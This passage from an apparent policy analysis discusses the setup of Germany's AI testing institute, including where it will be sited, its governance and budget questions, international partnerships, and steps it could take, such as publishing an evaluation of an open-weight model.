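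Saarbrücken's researchers are an advantage, but the institute could work with them from Berlin. The Saarland also presents its bid as a way to turn the state into a technology center. Regional development is a legitimate aim of federal policy, but it has little to do with how well an institute tests models. The government has apparently not chosen a site for the second phase, and the Saarland's economy minister plans to try again. Until the government decides, an expert who moves to Berlin for the job can't be sure the institute will stay there.

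### The first months

The government's quick start is a modest achievement, because the BSI was already doing part of the work. Pralle and colleagues still described the legal form and the second-phase site as undecided when they last revised their report, in mid-October. They discuss several funding proposals but give no approved budget and name no director. The government may have settled some of these questions since.

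The institute's partnerships were still at the discussion stage. It was in contact with the AI Office and with the British and French, and Germany had issued joint statements with both countries that pointed towards membership of the international network. A joint test with the British would be better evidence of a working partnership, and would show whether the German team can run such a test.

A published evaluation of a named model would be the clearest sign of progress. The BSI could start on one now, using an open-weight model and public cyber benchmarks. Hiring a well-known technical leader from outside government would be harder, because the institute has to do it before parliament relaxes the pay rules.
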